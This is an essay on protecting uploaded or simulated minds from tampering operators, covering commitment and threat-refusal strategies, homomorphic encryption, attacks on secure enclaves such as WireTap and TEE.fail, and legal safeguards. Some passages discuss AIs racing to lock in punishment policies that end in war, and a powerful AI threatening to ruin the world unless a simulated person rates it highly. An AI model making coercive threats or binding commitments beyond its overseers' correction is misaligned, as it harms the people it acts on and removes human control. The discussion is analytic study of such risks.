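The commitment can even give outsiders a new way to interfere. Suppose a defendant's trial depends on a simulated witness who has announced that she won't testify after any tampering. The defendant can silence her by sending her an obviously fake newspaper, so he doesn't need a convincing forgery. She would do better to choose the response that the tamperer wants least, such as asking the court to restore a copy of her from before the newspaper arrived and let the copy testify. If the operator is honest, this would protect her testimony.

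Tamperers who want output may use suffering to get it. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) warned that a person who lost a single copy to pirates might end up with millions of copies "tortured into working" in hidden corners, and that torturing an upload's mind needn't leave any physical evidence. He expected uploads to be somewhat paranoid as a result, and to prefer physical bodies with skulls that would self-destruct if anyone broke in or if the owner gave the command. This commitment doesn't depend on courage, and it protects a person in a robot body from whoever steals the body, though not from a thief who has already found a backup.

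### Copies who enforce the commitment from outside

A captive copy can't report anything once someone rewinds her, but copies of her elsewhere can still act. If they would punish anyone who tampered with one of them, a tamperer has to consider them as well as the captive.

Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, describes superorganisms, groups of related emulations who are each ready to sacrifice themselves for shared aims. Such groups might be very good at keeping commitments, and he thinks competition would favour them. A group could save one member's state when she was at her most alert, make a copy for each short task, and delete the copy afterwards. This might multiply her output severalfold, but most people would object to the deletion. Once wages had fallen to little more than the cost of hardware, groups whose members didn't object could outbid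 everyone else for computers.

Some people might readily accept these terms because they share Parfit's view of what matters in survival. Shulman adds that people with a narrower view of identity might still die for a cause, as soldiers do, especially if other copies could take up their projects.

Someone who feels this way is hard to blackmail with deletion. A group of such people can also make believable threats that would do the group great harm if carried out. In Shulman's example, a country can destroy its rival by striking first, but retaliation will kill 90 per cent of its own inhabitants. That would be a disaster for ordinary people, but no worse than the deletions of a normal working day for a superorganism that can replace its dead as soon as it builds new hardware. The superorganism can therefore credibly threaten to retaliate against a thief, but it would also be hard to deter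 for the same reason.

The group has to know that its members are loyal. Shulman suggests using psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, then deleting each copy before experience can change its values. The members agree to let the group use these operator's powers on them. A thief who steals one member can use the same powers on her, and any trick that works on her will probably work on all the others who came from the same saved state.

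Shulman also proposes that two states that don't trust each other could monitor each other through a joint inspection team made up of copies from both sides. The team would work inside an open-source program designed to protect it from tampering. Every member could examine the team's sensor data and alert the world independently. Messages would be short and public so that nobody could hide a code in them, and regularly rewinding the inspectors would stop them from taking secrets home.

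A pension fund could copy part of this by having three different advisers read every report, each with their own line to an outside auditor. If each independently misses 5 per cent of forgeries, all three will miss only one in 8,000. A tamperer who could rewind all three would need 8,000 attempts on average, at a cost of 800, for a gain of 100. Three copies of one adviser would help much less, because they would tend to miss the same forgeries. The line to the auditor matters even more, because an auditor whom the tamperer can't rewind may stop the attempts at the first alarm.

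Hanson expects copies to cooperate in a less extreme way. He calls all the copies of one original human a clan, and predicts that they will trust each other more than family members or identical twins do today. Clans would borrow money, negotiate wages and accept legal liability as units, so each would have a reputation to protect. Such a clan could refuse to work for anyone who had abused a member. If it finds out with probability *r*, and its boycott costs the offender *L*, it deters a tamperer who would otherwise make 93 when

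*rL* > 93.

A hospital chain that employs 200 copies of a surgeon and makes a profit of 10 on each has 2,000 to lose from a boycott, so a chance of just under 5 per cent that its tampering will be discovered is enough to deter it. The threat of a boycott does not deter a gang that employs none of the copies.

The clan also has to find out what is happening, and the captive can't tell them. Copies who work for the same hospital could compare their experiences or insist on unannounced visits, but they can't visit a copy they don't know about. They also can't be sure of each other's loyalty. In his 1994 essay, Hanson thought that some families of copies might be very loyal while others fought constantly. Two copies who have spent fifty years in different jobs may have little in common beyond their childhood.

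Hanson replied to Shulman in a blog post, *Shulman On Superorgs*, pointing out that evolution and human organisations both achieve strong loyalty in small teams but much less in nations. Keeping everyone's values the same may be inefficient, because people who adapt to different jobs change in different ways, and a group that keeps going back to one saved state would lose most of what its members learn. He thought property rights, contracts and trade would provide most of the benefits that Shulman expected from shared values. Copies could agree to the terms of their lives before being created. Even a perfectly loyal clan would need property rights to stop copies of other people from enslaving its members.

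Hanson is probably right that such groups wouldn't grow to cover a whole civilisation, but a much smaller group can deter tampering. The surgeons can sustain a boycott if they care more about each other's safety than about one employer's wages, and if they hold out when the hospital offers double pay to anyone who breaks it. A clan of ten thousand may contain somebody in debt who accepts, and the others have to be able to punish her or do without her.

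### Ignoring threats

Tamperers can make threats too. A thief may tell the security chief that he will torture her unless she gives him the password. She could adopt a policy of never giving in to threats. If the thief knows she follows it, he has no reason to threaten her, at least when carrying out a threat would leave him worse off.

Suppose that making the threat costs 5, carrying it out costs another 10, and the password is worth 100. If she gives in with probability *q*, the threat pays when

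100*q* > 5 + 10(1 − *q*),

or when *q* is above about 14 per cent. Her policy therefore doesn't have to be perfect, but it has to hold at least 86 per cent of the time. If the thief enjoys torture, the second cost becomes a benefit and he may make the threat even though she never gives in.

The thief also has to know whether the upload would give in to threats. If he can't tell firm people from weak ones, he will go by the average, and when one person in five gives in, threatening everybody is worthwhile. People who give in therefore put the firm ones in danger. An upload has an advantage because the thief may be able to inspect her mind and see that threats are useless. But he may do this by threatening a few copies and seeing how they respond, and those copies don't benefit if their refusal deters later threats.

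Kokotajlo (2019) observes in *The "Commitment Races" problem* that even someone who cares only about consequences won't hand over their lunch money to a bully if that would invite more bullying. A stolen copy of an uploaded mind often lacks this reason to resist, since the thief may delete her as soon as she has answered. If she weighs the consequences at that moment, giving in may well look better. Only a policy that she adopted before the theft and follows without reconsidering will protect her.

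The policy also needs a definition of a threat. A thief who says "talk or I'll hurt you" is clearly making one, and a hosting firm that says "pay the new price or we'll stop running you" is less clearly doing so. In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), David Gauthier required people who want to cooperate not to make each other worse off than they would have been without any interaction, except to avoid becoming worse off themselves. This standard works quite well for neighbours, but a simulated person may not be running at all without her operator, so almost anything the operator demands leaves her no worse off. She could instead compare the demand with what a decent operator would ask, but then she and the operator have to agree on what is decent.

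### Two people who won't give in

The opposite danger is that both sides commit and neither can back down. In the game of Chicken, two drivers race towards each other and the first to swerve loses. A driver who visibly throws out the steering wheel wins, because the other now has to swerve. If both do it at once, they crash. Kokotajlo argues that agents who care only about consequences are in this situation whenever they bargain. He describes them as bullies, because they threaten anyone who might give in and can't retaliate, and as cowards, because they give in to any threat already in place. Each therefore wants to commit first, which leaves less time to think about what to commit to.

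Committing "before" someone here means that they learn of your commitment while they are still free to choose, whichever commitment came first in time. An operator who can read a simulated person's mind will learn of her policy, but she may know nothing about the operator's. Oddly, her ignorance gives her an advantage. If she is already committed, the operator has to plan around her refusal, while she can't submit to a threat she has never heard of. The advantage disappears if the operator can edit her, or rewind her to a time when she was still undecided and tell her about the threat then.

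*The Commitment Races problem* gives an example of two advanced AIs that separately and rather hastily decide to punish anyone who bullies them. They define bullying slightly differently. One objects to any demand for more than the Nash bargaining solution, and the other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Years later they meet and cannot avoid a war that both would have preferred to prevent.

The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions are both standard ways to divide a benefit fairly. The Nash solution maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have gained. Suppose an upload and her hosting firm have £100 a day to divide and get nothing if they disagree. Both value money in proportion to the amount, except that she has no use for more than £60. The Nash solution gives them £50 each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky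 solution gives each side 62.5 per cent of its maximum, which is £37.50 for her and £62.50 for the firm. If she is committed to refusing less than her Nash share, and the firm to refusing less than its Kalai–Smorodinsky share, their demands exceed the £100 by £12.50. She then stops working, the firm stops the machine, and neither gets anything.

The essay considers the objection that making such a commitment seems foolish. It replies that everyone would benefit from waiting and learning more, but each agent can gain by going first, so an AI might fix its policy while it still knows too little to choose well. Another objection is that people rarely fight to the end over threats. The essay replies that people can't bind themselves very firmly, whereas an AI could do so by changing its code. The author gives the example of a friend who, as a toddler, would threaten to hold her breath until her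 parents gave her sweets, but luckily couldn't make herself do it.

An upload's ability to commit herself is somewhere between the toddler's and the AI's. On her own, she can resolve to refuse but, like anyone else, can later change her mind. With an engineer's help, she might make the refusal permanent, but then she couldn't correct it if she turned out to be wrong about the tampering. Since many of her alarms may be false, that is a good reason not to make it permanent.

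An upload can resist unfair demands without risking the whole benefit of a deal. Eliezer Yudkowsky has suggested, roughly, that she should sometimes accept an offer she considers unfair, but just rarely enough that the other side doesn't profit by making it. If the firm insists on £62.50 when the upload thinks £50 is fair, she can accept 79 per cent of the time. The firm then gets £49.38 on average, slightly less than if it had asked for £50. On average, the two sides lose about a fifth of the benefit, instead of all of it as they would if she always refused. Her rejections must be final, so this fails if the firm can rewind her and ask again until she accepts.

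*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) originally argued that an agent can easily resist influence from another agent by not simulating it until both have committed. Within days, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw in this argument. The revised claim is that the method may prevent a disaster if the two sides' commitments conflict only slightly. Other proposals include a compulsory waiting period, during which both sides could see each other's commitments and withdraw their own. That might work between two firms, but it would give the operator of a simulation time to study and remove a commitment made by someone inside it.

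### Output as payment

A simulated person can also offer her output as a reward for good behaviour. In Christiano's proposal, a powerful AI takes its goal from whatever an imagined person would conclude after long reflection. One commenter read this as an opportunity for trade. The people inside the calculation care about our world but can't act in it, so they could bargain with the AI, which cares only about the calculation's result. The AI would make our world go very well, and in return they would produce a result that it scores highly.

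Earlier discussions of Nelson's simulations assumed that humans would get, at best, a small share of a world controlled by a hostile AI. The commenter thought that choosing the AI's goal carefully might get humans almost all of it. This seems possible because the AI has no other use for the world, so it would lose very little by giving it up. The commenter called such an AI "instrumentally friendly", since it would treat people well only as a means to another end.

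On this reading, one of the proposal's weaknesses gives the woman in the calculation bargaining power. The AI would like her to choose a measure that is very easy to satisfy, so she can make that choice conditional on how it behaves. In the simplest version, she returns a single number between 0 and 1, and the AI wants it to be as high as possible. She could commit to returning 1 if the AI has treated the outside world well and 0 if it hasn't.

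Her commitment meets several of the conditions for deterrence better than the pension adviser's does. The AI can predict her, so it knows whether she is bluffing. If she refused, it would lose everything it cares about. It also can't improve its chances by rewinding her, because the definition fixes where she starts and what she sees, so repeating the calculation gives the same answer.

She still has to model the AI to find out how it has behaved, and she may find a threat instead of a kindness. The AI could commit to ruining the outside world unless she returns 1.

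If she cares about the outside world and decides only after seeing the threat, she will probably give in. To avoid this, she would have to commit to ignoring threats before seeing any, and the AI would have the same reason to commit before predicting her. If both commit, she returns 0 and the AI ruins the world.

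## Encryption and secure hardware as protection

An operator can remove a simulated person's commitment because they can read and write the data that make her up. Two technologies might limit that ability. Homomorphic encryption allows computation on encrypted data without decrypting it. Secure hardware is a chip that hides its contents from the rest of the computer, and so from the computer's administrator.

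### Calculating with hidden numbers

Ordinary encryption protects data stored on a disk or crossing a network, but a computer normally has to decrypt the data before processing it. An uploaded person thinks only while a computer is processing their data, so ordinary encryption protects them only while they are paused.

A cut-down version of a scheme that Marten van Dijk, Craig Gentry and colleagues published in 2010 shows how a computer can do better. Suppose a sister wants a hosting firm to run her uploaded brother without reading his mind. Running him is mostly a matter of adding and multiplying the numbers in his file. She picks a secret key, here 1,009, and encrypts each digit *m* as

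*c* = *m* + 10*r* + 1,009*q*,

where *r* and *q* are random whole numbers and *r* is small. To decrypt *c*, she divides it by 1,009, takes the remainder and reads its last digit.

1. She encrypts a 3 using *r* = 2 and *q* = 5, which gives 3 + 20 + 5,045 = 5,068.
2. She encrypts a 2 using *r* = 4 and *q* = 8, which gives 2 + 40 + 8,072 = 8,114.
3. The firm sees only 5,068 and 8,114. It adds them to get 13,182 and multiplies them to get 41,121,752.
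4. She divides both results by 1,009. The remainders are 65 and 966, and their last digits are 5 and 6, which are 3 + 2 and 3 × 2.

A real key has hundreds of digits, so the firm can't try every possible key. The random multiple of 10 is also needed, because without it an encrypted zero would be an exact multiple of the key, and the firm could find the key by taking the highest common factor of a few encrypted zeros.

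The method fails when the remainder is larger than the key. If the firm multiplies its product by 5,068 again, the remainder should be 966 × 23, or 22,218. Dividing by 1,009 reduces this to 20, so the sister reads 0 instead of 8, the last digit of 6 × 3. Each multiplication makes the remainder much larger, and a brain model has to keep multiplying for as long as it runs.

In 2009 Gentry found a way round this, called bootstrapping. The sister gives the firm a copy of the key that is itself encrypted. Decryption is a calculation, so the firm can carry it out on encrypted data with the encrypted key. This produces a fresh encryption of the same digit, with a small remainder, and the firm never sees the digit or the key. Bootstrapping takes a lot of computing. It took between 35 and 97 per cent of the running time in the programs tested in *WHET* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026).

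A brain emulation would be harder to run under encryption than simple arithmetic, because a neuron's firing threshold is neither an addition nor a multiplication. Programmers have to approximate such functions with polynomials, each accurate only over a chosen range of inputs. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) did this for a language model in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*. They set the ranges using ordinary text and acknowledge that some inputs may still fall outside them. An upload's neural activity during an epileptic seizure might well do so, and the firm running the encrypted upload couldn't see what had gone wrong.

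Most neurons are silent at any given moment, and a simulation can save work by skipping them. Encryption also rules this out, because a computer that can't read the data can't tell which neurons are silent.

### What encryption would and wouldn't stop

Encryption would hide the brother's thoughts, so the firm couldn't search his memory for the secret phrase he agreed with his sister, or see which shadow he was about to measure. The firm would still know when he was running and roughly how much he wrote. Fan and colleagues likewise treat a text's length and processing time as public.

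Encryption would also keep a thief from benefiting from repeated persuasion. With an encrypted copy of the bank's former head of security, he could still rewind her and question her 500 times, but every answer would be encrypted. He couldn't read the password, tell which attempt had worked or learn from the failures.

Targeted edits would be much harder, because the firm couldn't find the synapses that store a particular memory or check what else an edit had damaged. But it could still change numbers blindly. If it adds 1 to 5,068, the sister will read a 4 instead of a 3, although the firm knows neither digit. If it knows which part of the file holds the brain's fear circuits, it could weaken all of them at once. It could also run a program on the encrypted data that finds and suppresses a pattern of thought without anyone seeing the pattern. An operator that had perfected an edit on people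 whose data it could read might use it on someone whose data it couldn't.

Fan and colleagues leave this danger out by assuming that the server may try to read the data but will follow instructions. An abusive operator wouldn't follow them, so the sister would also need proof that the firm had run the right program on the right data. Cryptographers can attach such a proof to a result, but this takes even more computing.

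The firm can stop running an encrypted file, delete it, slow it down or copy it without reading it. An encrypted copy runs just as well as the original, and the person in it is just as much a prisoner. The firm can rewind the brother just as easily, because last March's encrypted file is still a valid state of him. To make rewinding less useful, the sister could keep a count of how many steps he has run and refuse to decrypt anything from a state with an old count. The firm would then gain nothing from his work after a rewind, but it could still rewind him, and nobody would read the letters he wrote afterward.

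### Who holds the key

Suppose a firm runs an encrypted simulation of a woman's brother. If the firm holds the key, it can read his file whenever it likes, and encryption protects him only from thieves who take the file without the key. He could memorise the key himself, but everything he writes leaves the simulation encrypted, so someone outside also needs the key to read it. If his sister has it, she could ask the firm for a copy of his file and read all of it, because the same key decrypts both the file and his letters.

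She could instead divide the key among five trustees so that decrypting anything takes at least three of them. If each has an independent 10 per cent chance of being corrupt, the chance that at least three are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent. Losing the key would be as bad as leaking it, since nobody could ever hear from the brother again. If each trustee has an independent 10 per cent chance of losing their part, the chance of losing the key is also about 0.9 per cent.

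Encryption doesn't stop the firm from showing the brother false things. In many schemes anyone can encrypt a message, though only the key holder can decrypt one, so the firm could invent a letter or a view of his old street and feed it in. The sister can sign her letters, and the encrypted program can check the signatures before he sees anything. This is safer than any check he might make with the firm's calculator, because the firm can't watch the program's check, and can't rig it if it has to prove that it ran the right program. But a signature shows only who sent something, so even if a camera in his old street signed its pictures, someone could hold a screen in front of it. Signatures also don't stop the firm from rewinding him and reusing old letters.

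### The cost in speed

Kim and colleagues describe an image-recognition network that takes a fraction of a second on an ordinary processor but can take 1,447 seconds with encryption, over 30,000 times as long. They designed a chip that should run such networks with encryption in 33 to 239 milliseconds. Intel has already demonstrated Heracles, a chip for encrypted arithmetic. According to *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it* (Tom's Hardware), it is 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server processor at the same encrypted operations. Graphics chips working on unencrypted data are also far faster than such a processor, so Heracles closes less of the gap between encrypted and unencrypted computing than it seems to.

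Language models give a better idea of how much encryption slows a large network. Fan and colleagues ran Llama-3-8B, a model with eight billion parameters, on 128 encrypted tokens (word fragments) in 366.4 seconds, using one Nvidia H100 chip. Two months later, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reported 94.5 seconds on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Without encryption, the job takes about two trillion operations, which an H100 can do in roughly a hundredth of a second. By this rough estimate, encryption still makes the model about 10,000 times slower.

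Sandberg and Bostrom estimated in 2008 that emulating a human brain as a network of simple spiking neurons would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, and that modelling each cell's electrical behaviour in detail would take about 10²². The fastest supercomputers manage a little more than 10¹⁸. With a 10,000-fold slowdown, a machine running at 10¹⁸ operations per second would need nearly three hours to run one second of the simpler emulation, and about 27 years to run a day. One second of the more detailed emulation would take over three years.

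These figures are probably optimistic for an upload. The system that Fan and colleagues built encrypts the text but not the model's parameters, so it mostly multiplies encrypted numbers by ordinary ones. An upload's parameters are the strengths of his synapses, which hold his memories, so the sister would have to encrypt them too. The system would then have to multiply encrypted numbers by each other, which takes an extra step that accounts for most of the computation in this kind of encryption.

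Encrypted data also takes up far more memory. In the scheme that Kim and colleagues use, a block of encrypted data can take up 24 megabytes and holds about 33,000 numbers, or nearly 800 bytes per number. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses. At one number per synapse, they would take up about 77 petabytes encrypted, compared with 0.4 petabytes unencrypted at four bytes each. Moving that much data is slow. *Rosemary* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that existing systems spend 71 to 85 per cent of their time moving encrypted data between storage and processor.

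Encrypting only part of the upload would take less computation. The firm might run his visual system unencrypted and encrypt the rest, but it could then see whatever he was looking at and perhaps what he was imagining.

### Chips that keep secrets from their owners

Secure hardware is much faster than computing on encrypted data because the processor works on unencrypted numbers. The processor sets aside a protected region of memory and encrypts whatever it stores there. The operating system and any administrator who controls it can read only the encrypted version.

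The sister needs to know that her brother is really running on such a chip, and that the program running him is the one she approved. Remote attestation, a signed statement by a chip about which program it is running, is meant to tell her. It works roughly like this:

1. She sends the chip a random number, so that the firm can't answer with an old statement.
2. The chip computes a fingerprint of the program it has loaded, a short number that changes if anyone alters the program. It signs the fingerprint and her random number with a key that the manufacturer vouches for.
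3. She checks the signature with the manufacturer's certificate, and compares the fingerprint with that of the program she approved.
4. If both are right, she sends the key to her brother's file through an encrypted channel that ends inside the chip.

In principle this gives her more than homomorphic encryption would. The approved program could refuse to edit him, show him only signed letters and keep a counter to prevent rewinding. A stolen copy of the file would be useless on any other machine, but the firm could still switch off the power.

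The chip also needs protection from physical tampering. Banks keep their most valuable encryption keys in tamper-resistant boxes whose sensors detect drilling, freezing or a change in voltage and then wipe the keys. These boxes are small and hold little data, whereas a human emulation might fill a hall with processors, which need cooling and repairs, so somebody would have to go in regularly. A false alarm would also be far more serious than at a bank, because wiping the only key to the brother's file would in effect kill him.

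### Attacks from inside the building

In autumn 2025 researchers published three physical attacks on the secure chips used in data centres. Each used a small circuit board placed between the processor and its memory.

Battering RAM, developed by researchers at KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, was the cheapest of these attacks. It uses a board that redirects the processor's requests to the wrong part of memory. According to Intel, this let the researchers read and write data in the protected region. KU Leuven put the board's price at under 50 euros and said that an attacker needs only limited access to the motherboard, such as a maintenance worker has, and leaves no trace.

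WireTap only watches the traffic between processor and memory. SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security* reported that the attack needs physical access and less than $1,000 of second-hand electronics, and extracts the key the chip uses to sign its attestations. In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues, some of whom also worked on WireTap, extended the method to newer Intel and AMD servers. This attacker must also control the core of the operating system, according to Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025), but a hosting firm already has that control.

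WireTap and TEE.fail exploit a weakness in the chips' memory encryption. The same data in the same place always look the same when encrypted, so someone watching can recognise repeated values and work out secrets from them. With a stolen signing key, an attacker can make any computer appear to be a secure one. Chuang and colleagues ran programs with no protection and still passed the checks for Nvidia's secure graphics chips. If the brother's firm did this, his sister's check would succeed at every step, and she would send his key to an unprotected machine.

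AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no fix for this attack because physical attacks are out of scope, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position. Intel recommends an optional mode on newer processors that gives more protection against attacks like Battering RAM, but says its standard memory encryption offers no protection against replay by someone with physical access. Replay means putting old data back into memory, which would return an uploaded mind to an earlier state.

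Earlier chips protected against replay. Chuang and colleagues explain that manufacturers dropped this protection to increase secure memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. The secure memory on the earlier chips could hold about a millionth of the brother's synapses.

An operator has physical access to the hardware by definition. Chuang and colleagues point out that secure chips rely on the operator for physical security, even though many customers use them because they don't trust the operator. Secure hardware is still worth having against a gang that breaks in over the internet, or a technician who has a password but can't enter the building. But it adds perhaps $1,000 to the building owner's cost of tampering, which is little to someone who hopes to control a pension fund's purchases.

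One remedy is to keep the upload's machine in a building that isn't owned by the firm that profits from the upload. Some customers now check where a machine is, or accept only particular processors they know are in secure places. A woman whose brother had been uploaded would then have to trust whoever guards those places, unless he could own the machine himself, as Sandberg has proposed for emulations. If the firm and the guards are independent, they would have to collude to read or edit him.

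### Keeping out the inspectors

Encryption that stops an operator from reading a mind also stops the police from finding out whether somebody is torturing it. This problem came up in the comments on a post about emulations on Hanson's blog, Overcoming Bias. Somebody had suggested a worldwide system that could inspect any computer but would otherwise leave people alone, and a reader asked what it would do about a computation under homomorphic encryption.

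The same reader raised two other objections. Inspection can leak secrets, since attackers have stolen keys by timing how a processor uses its memory. And by Rice's theorem, no general method can decide what an arbitrary program will do. The theorem is a weaker objection than it sounds, because inspectors could license a few programs for running people and treat anything else as suspicious.

Encryption is a more serious obstacle, but mainly when criminals rent other people's computers. A gang with its own warehouse can lock the door and run its victims unencrypted, thousands of times faster than under homomorphic encryption. If the gang does use homomorphic encryption, its electricity use should be easy to notice, although inspectors would still have to distinguish its warehouse from an ordinary data centre.

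Private homes pose a similar problem, and most countries accept that some abuse will go unseen there in return for privacy. But neighbours can hear shouting, and a victim may get to a telephone. An encrypted captive can leave or call for help only if the program allows it, so inspectors might do better to require that it does than to read minds. They could use attestation to check, without seeing anyone's thoughts, that every licensed machine runs a program that lets its inhabitants contact an outside advocate. However, they would be relying on chips that the operator may be able to fool.

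The trustees could also inspect a mind without decrypting it. A program would examine the encrypted data for signs of severe distress and produce a single encrypted yes or no, which the trustees would decrypt. The Internet Society's *Homomorphic Encryption* (2023) mentions proposals to scan encrypted files for illegal content, and warns that some claims about the technology are unrealistic. The trustees would have to strictly limit the questions asked about a mind, because forty yes-or-no answers are enough to pick out one password from a trillion. The test would also miss anyone the operator had edited to feel content.

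### Would an encrypted person be conscious?

All this assumes that an encrypted simulation still contains a person to protect. In a talk described in *Could a Quantum Computer Have Subjective Experience?*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked whether an encrypted simulation would be conscious if someone had lost the key. In *Homomorphically encrypted consciousness and its implications*, Jessica Taylor (writing as jessicata, 2025) argues that it probably would be.

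Taylor starts by assuming that an ordinary emulation can be conscious. Suppose a company encrypts its emulated workers, keeps the key and decrypts their finished work, hoping to get the work without anyone experiencing doing it. The workers might even write papers about consciousness. Taylor sees encryption as just another layer of software between the hardware and the mind, and she thinks it very doubtful that it could remove the experience and leave the papers.

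Now someone moves the key away from the computer, one centimetre at a time, until it is a light-year away. It would be odd if the worker's experience stopped at a particular centimetre, or faded along the way, without any effect on the work. If the experience needed both the computer and the distant key, it would also be hard to say where it was happening. Finally someone destroys the key. If that ended the experience immediately, the worker's mind would depend on a distant event that had no physical effect on the computer. Taylor concludes that the encrypted worker is probably conscious even when no key exists.

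The argument resembles Chalmers's thought experiment of replacing neurons one by one, and people who reject that will reject this too. Those who tie consciousness to the physical causes inside a machine, as Tononi and Koch do, have an extra reason to reject it, because encryption thoroughly scrambles those causes. In an ordinary emulation, an engineer can point to the number that represents a synapse and watch it affect the next neuron. In an encrypted one, the same organisation is there only if the numbers are interpreted with the key, and functionalists have to decide whether that is enough for consciousness.

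*Ambiguous encryption implies that consciousness cannot be simulated* (2020) uses a simplified form of homomorphic encryption to argue for a much stronger claim, that no algorithm can generate the experiences of a particular human being and that uploading will therefore generally fail to reproduce the original's consciousness. Ambiguity is easy to produce with the small numbers above, because nothing in the firm's computer shows which sum it is doing when it adds 5,068 and 8,114. If the key is 1,009, it is adding 3 and 2. If the key is 1,201, it is adding 4 and 8, and the sum correctly ends in 2.

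But this ambiguity should disappear in a whole brain. A wrong key may happen to decrypt two numbers into something sensible, but over trillions of numbers and a long series of multiplications it will almost certainly produce nonsense. This also helps answer the old objection to functionalism that even a rock carries out any computation under a complicated enough interpretation. The rock's interpretation has to contain the whole computation, whereas interpreting the encrypted worker takes only a key and a short decryption program, even if nobody can find the key.

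Taylor argues that the encrypted worker knows what she is thinking, but someone who knew the present state of every particle in the universe couldn't work it out in any reasonable time. Taylor finds it hard to believe that a mind could contain facts that nobody could efficiently compute even from the whole of reality. She therefore suspects that reality either has more computing power than physics allows or contains information that physics leaves out, either of which would make strict physicalism false.

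This conclusion seems hasty. Physicalists hold that the physical facts determine the mental facts, but they needn't hold that anyone could quickly work out the mental facts from the physical ones. The 617-digit number that the brother memorised determines its two prime factors, though no ordinary computer can find them in a reasonable time. A reader of Taylor's essay similarly replied that they saw no reason why someone who knew the physical state of a brain should be able to compute its contents efficiently.

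The argument that the worker is conscious doesn't depend on this conclusion. If the argument is right, a company can't avoid its duties to emulated workers by encrypting them. It also means that if the brother's trustees lose his key, he goes on thinking and writing letters for as long as the firm runs the machine, but nobody can read the letters or check whether he wants to continue. The firm could pause him and keep the file, in case somebody finds the missing parts of the key.

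## Ownership, law and competing guardians

Neither encryption nor today's secure chips can fully protect a simulated person from whoever controls the building that houses the hardware. The remaining protections are institutional, and they all give someone else power over the operator, which they may also abuse.

### Owning the machine

Sandberg, as quoted by Chomanski, proposed in a 2014 paper that emulated people should have strict privacy and should either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it, because it is in a sense their body. Suppose an uploaded man who keeps accounts for a hosting firm buys the machine he runs on. The firm is then more like his landlord. It needs his permission to open the case, and if it raises the rent, he can have the machine collected.

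The comparison with a body matters because the law treats bodies differently from other property. A bank can repossess a borrower's house but not his kidney. If the machine is ordinary property, the brother can borrow money against it, and a creditor could stop him running by seizing it for an unpaid debt. If it has the status of a body, creditors can't touch it, but he may not be able to sell it either, and he will want to when he replaces it, because computers wear out within years. A workable rule would probably let him replace his machine but never leave him without one.

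Someone who plans to upload can save up for the hardware, but a mind created inside a simulation starts with nothing. Its creator would have to supply the machine, as parents have to support a child. If several people share one large computer, they could own it jointly, like the residents of a block of flats, but each would then have reason to worry about who has administrator access.

Owning the machine also doesn't ensure that the brother can protect himself. He can enforce his rights only if he knows that someone has violated them and can get a message to a lawyer. If the firm has rewound him, he doesn't know he has a claim. Ownership would protect him much better if his sister could inspect the machine and sue in his name. He would need Sandberg's privacy rule as well, because his ownership covers only that machine, and a firm that copied him before he bought it can run the copy on its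 own hardware.

Chomanski objects that the people making and enforcing these rules would be ordinary people, whom the proposal assumes can't be trusted with such power. The objection is fair but proves less than he suggests. A judge gains nothing from the brother's bookkeeping, so she doesn't need exceptional virtue to rule against the firm. If the firm would abuse its power in 10 per cent of cases and the courts would fail to stop it in 30 per cent of those, abuse would occur in 3 per cent of all cases. This benefit disappears if the firm can choose or bribe the judge. Chomanski himself wants a system in which no single party has to be trusted, and private ownership with independent courts is a modest example of one.

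### Licences, inspectors and review boards

Chomanski looks for an approach between no regulation and a ban. A ban would forgo the benefits of emulation and might leave it to criminals. He wants a way to vet the creators of emulations, monitor them afterwards and punish those who exploit the vulnerable. He then asks how well existing institutions do these jobs.

Licensing gives power to the office that issues the licences. In 1980 the philosopher Hugh LaFollette proposed licensing parents. Christopher Freiman replied in 2022 that, even if we know what makes a competent parent, politics rather than evidence would often decide the rules. Chomanski expects the same for emulation, especially if a licence brings money or prestige, because firms would then try to capture the office. He accepts that this is speculation, since no country licenses ordinary parents. Adoption might be a better test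 of the prediction, because agencies do vet adoptive parents. Even an honest office could assess a firm only as it is now, and a firm that deserves its licence today may have a new owner in five years.

On monitoring, Chomanski cites Russell and colleagues (2018), and other studies they discuss, as evidence that mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations have no effect on children's wellbeing. If the studies are right, inspecting a hosting firm may help the minds it hosts less than we would hope. But even if reporting rules and investigations make no measurable difference, laws against abuse could still have a large effect by deterring parents who are never investigated.

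He also cites reports by the Parental Rights Foundation, which campaigns for parents' rights, of child-protection officials abusing their position. He calls this evidence anecdotal. It can show that such abuse happens but not how often, and anyone could collect similar stories about private guardians.

Review boards are committees that approve research on people and animals. John Basl pointed out in 2013 that research on artificial consciousness has no such oversight. Chomanski cites one severe critic of the boards, Todd Zywicki, and three papers on the lack of workable criteria for judging how well they perform. The three papers are reason to be unsure how well the boards work, but not evidence that they fail. A bigger problem is that the boards oversee research, so they would not cover a firm that rents out uploaded accountants.

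Chomanski's best evidence concerns animals. An emulated cat or dog might need something like the American Animal Welfare Act, but the Act's rules exclude farm animals, as well as the rats and mice that laboratories use most. He adds that some scholars think officials underenforce the Act, and that one thinks it harms animals overall. Legislators protected pets but exempted many of the animals that industry and science depend on, and they might similarly protect people's uploaded relatives but exempt uploaded workers.

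So the evidence shows that public protectors are sometimes weak and often hard to assess, but not that private ones would do better. There are no private protectors of simulated people whose record he could examine, and he describes his own alternative as a sketch.

### Protection as a business

Chomanski thinks the main fault in these arrangements is that a simulated person who is badly protected can't go elsewhere. He therefore imagines protection as a service that simulated people buy. If they do useful work, they can earn money, and they would presumably spend some of it on their safety. Protection agencies would compete for their business. An agency that neglected its customers would lose them, and its rivals would have a reason to watch for neglect, because they could sign up those customers themselves.

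He considers the objection that an operator could run people in secret. He replies that secrecy would hamper any system, and that a project with so much equipment and so many staff would be hard to hide. Agencies would also have a reason to hunt for hidden laboratories, perhaps by monitoring electricity use.

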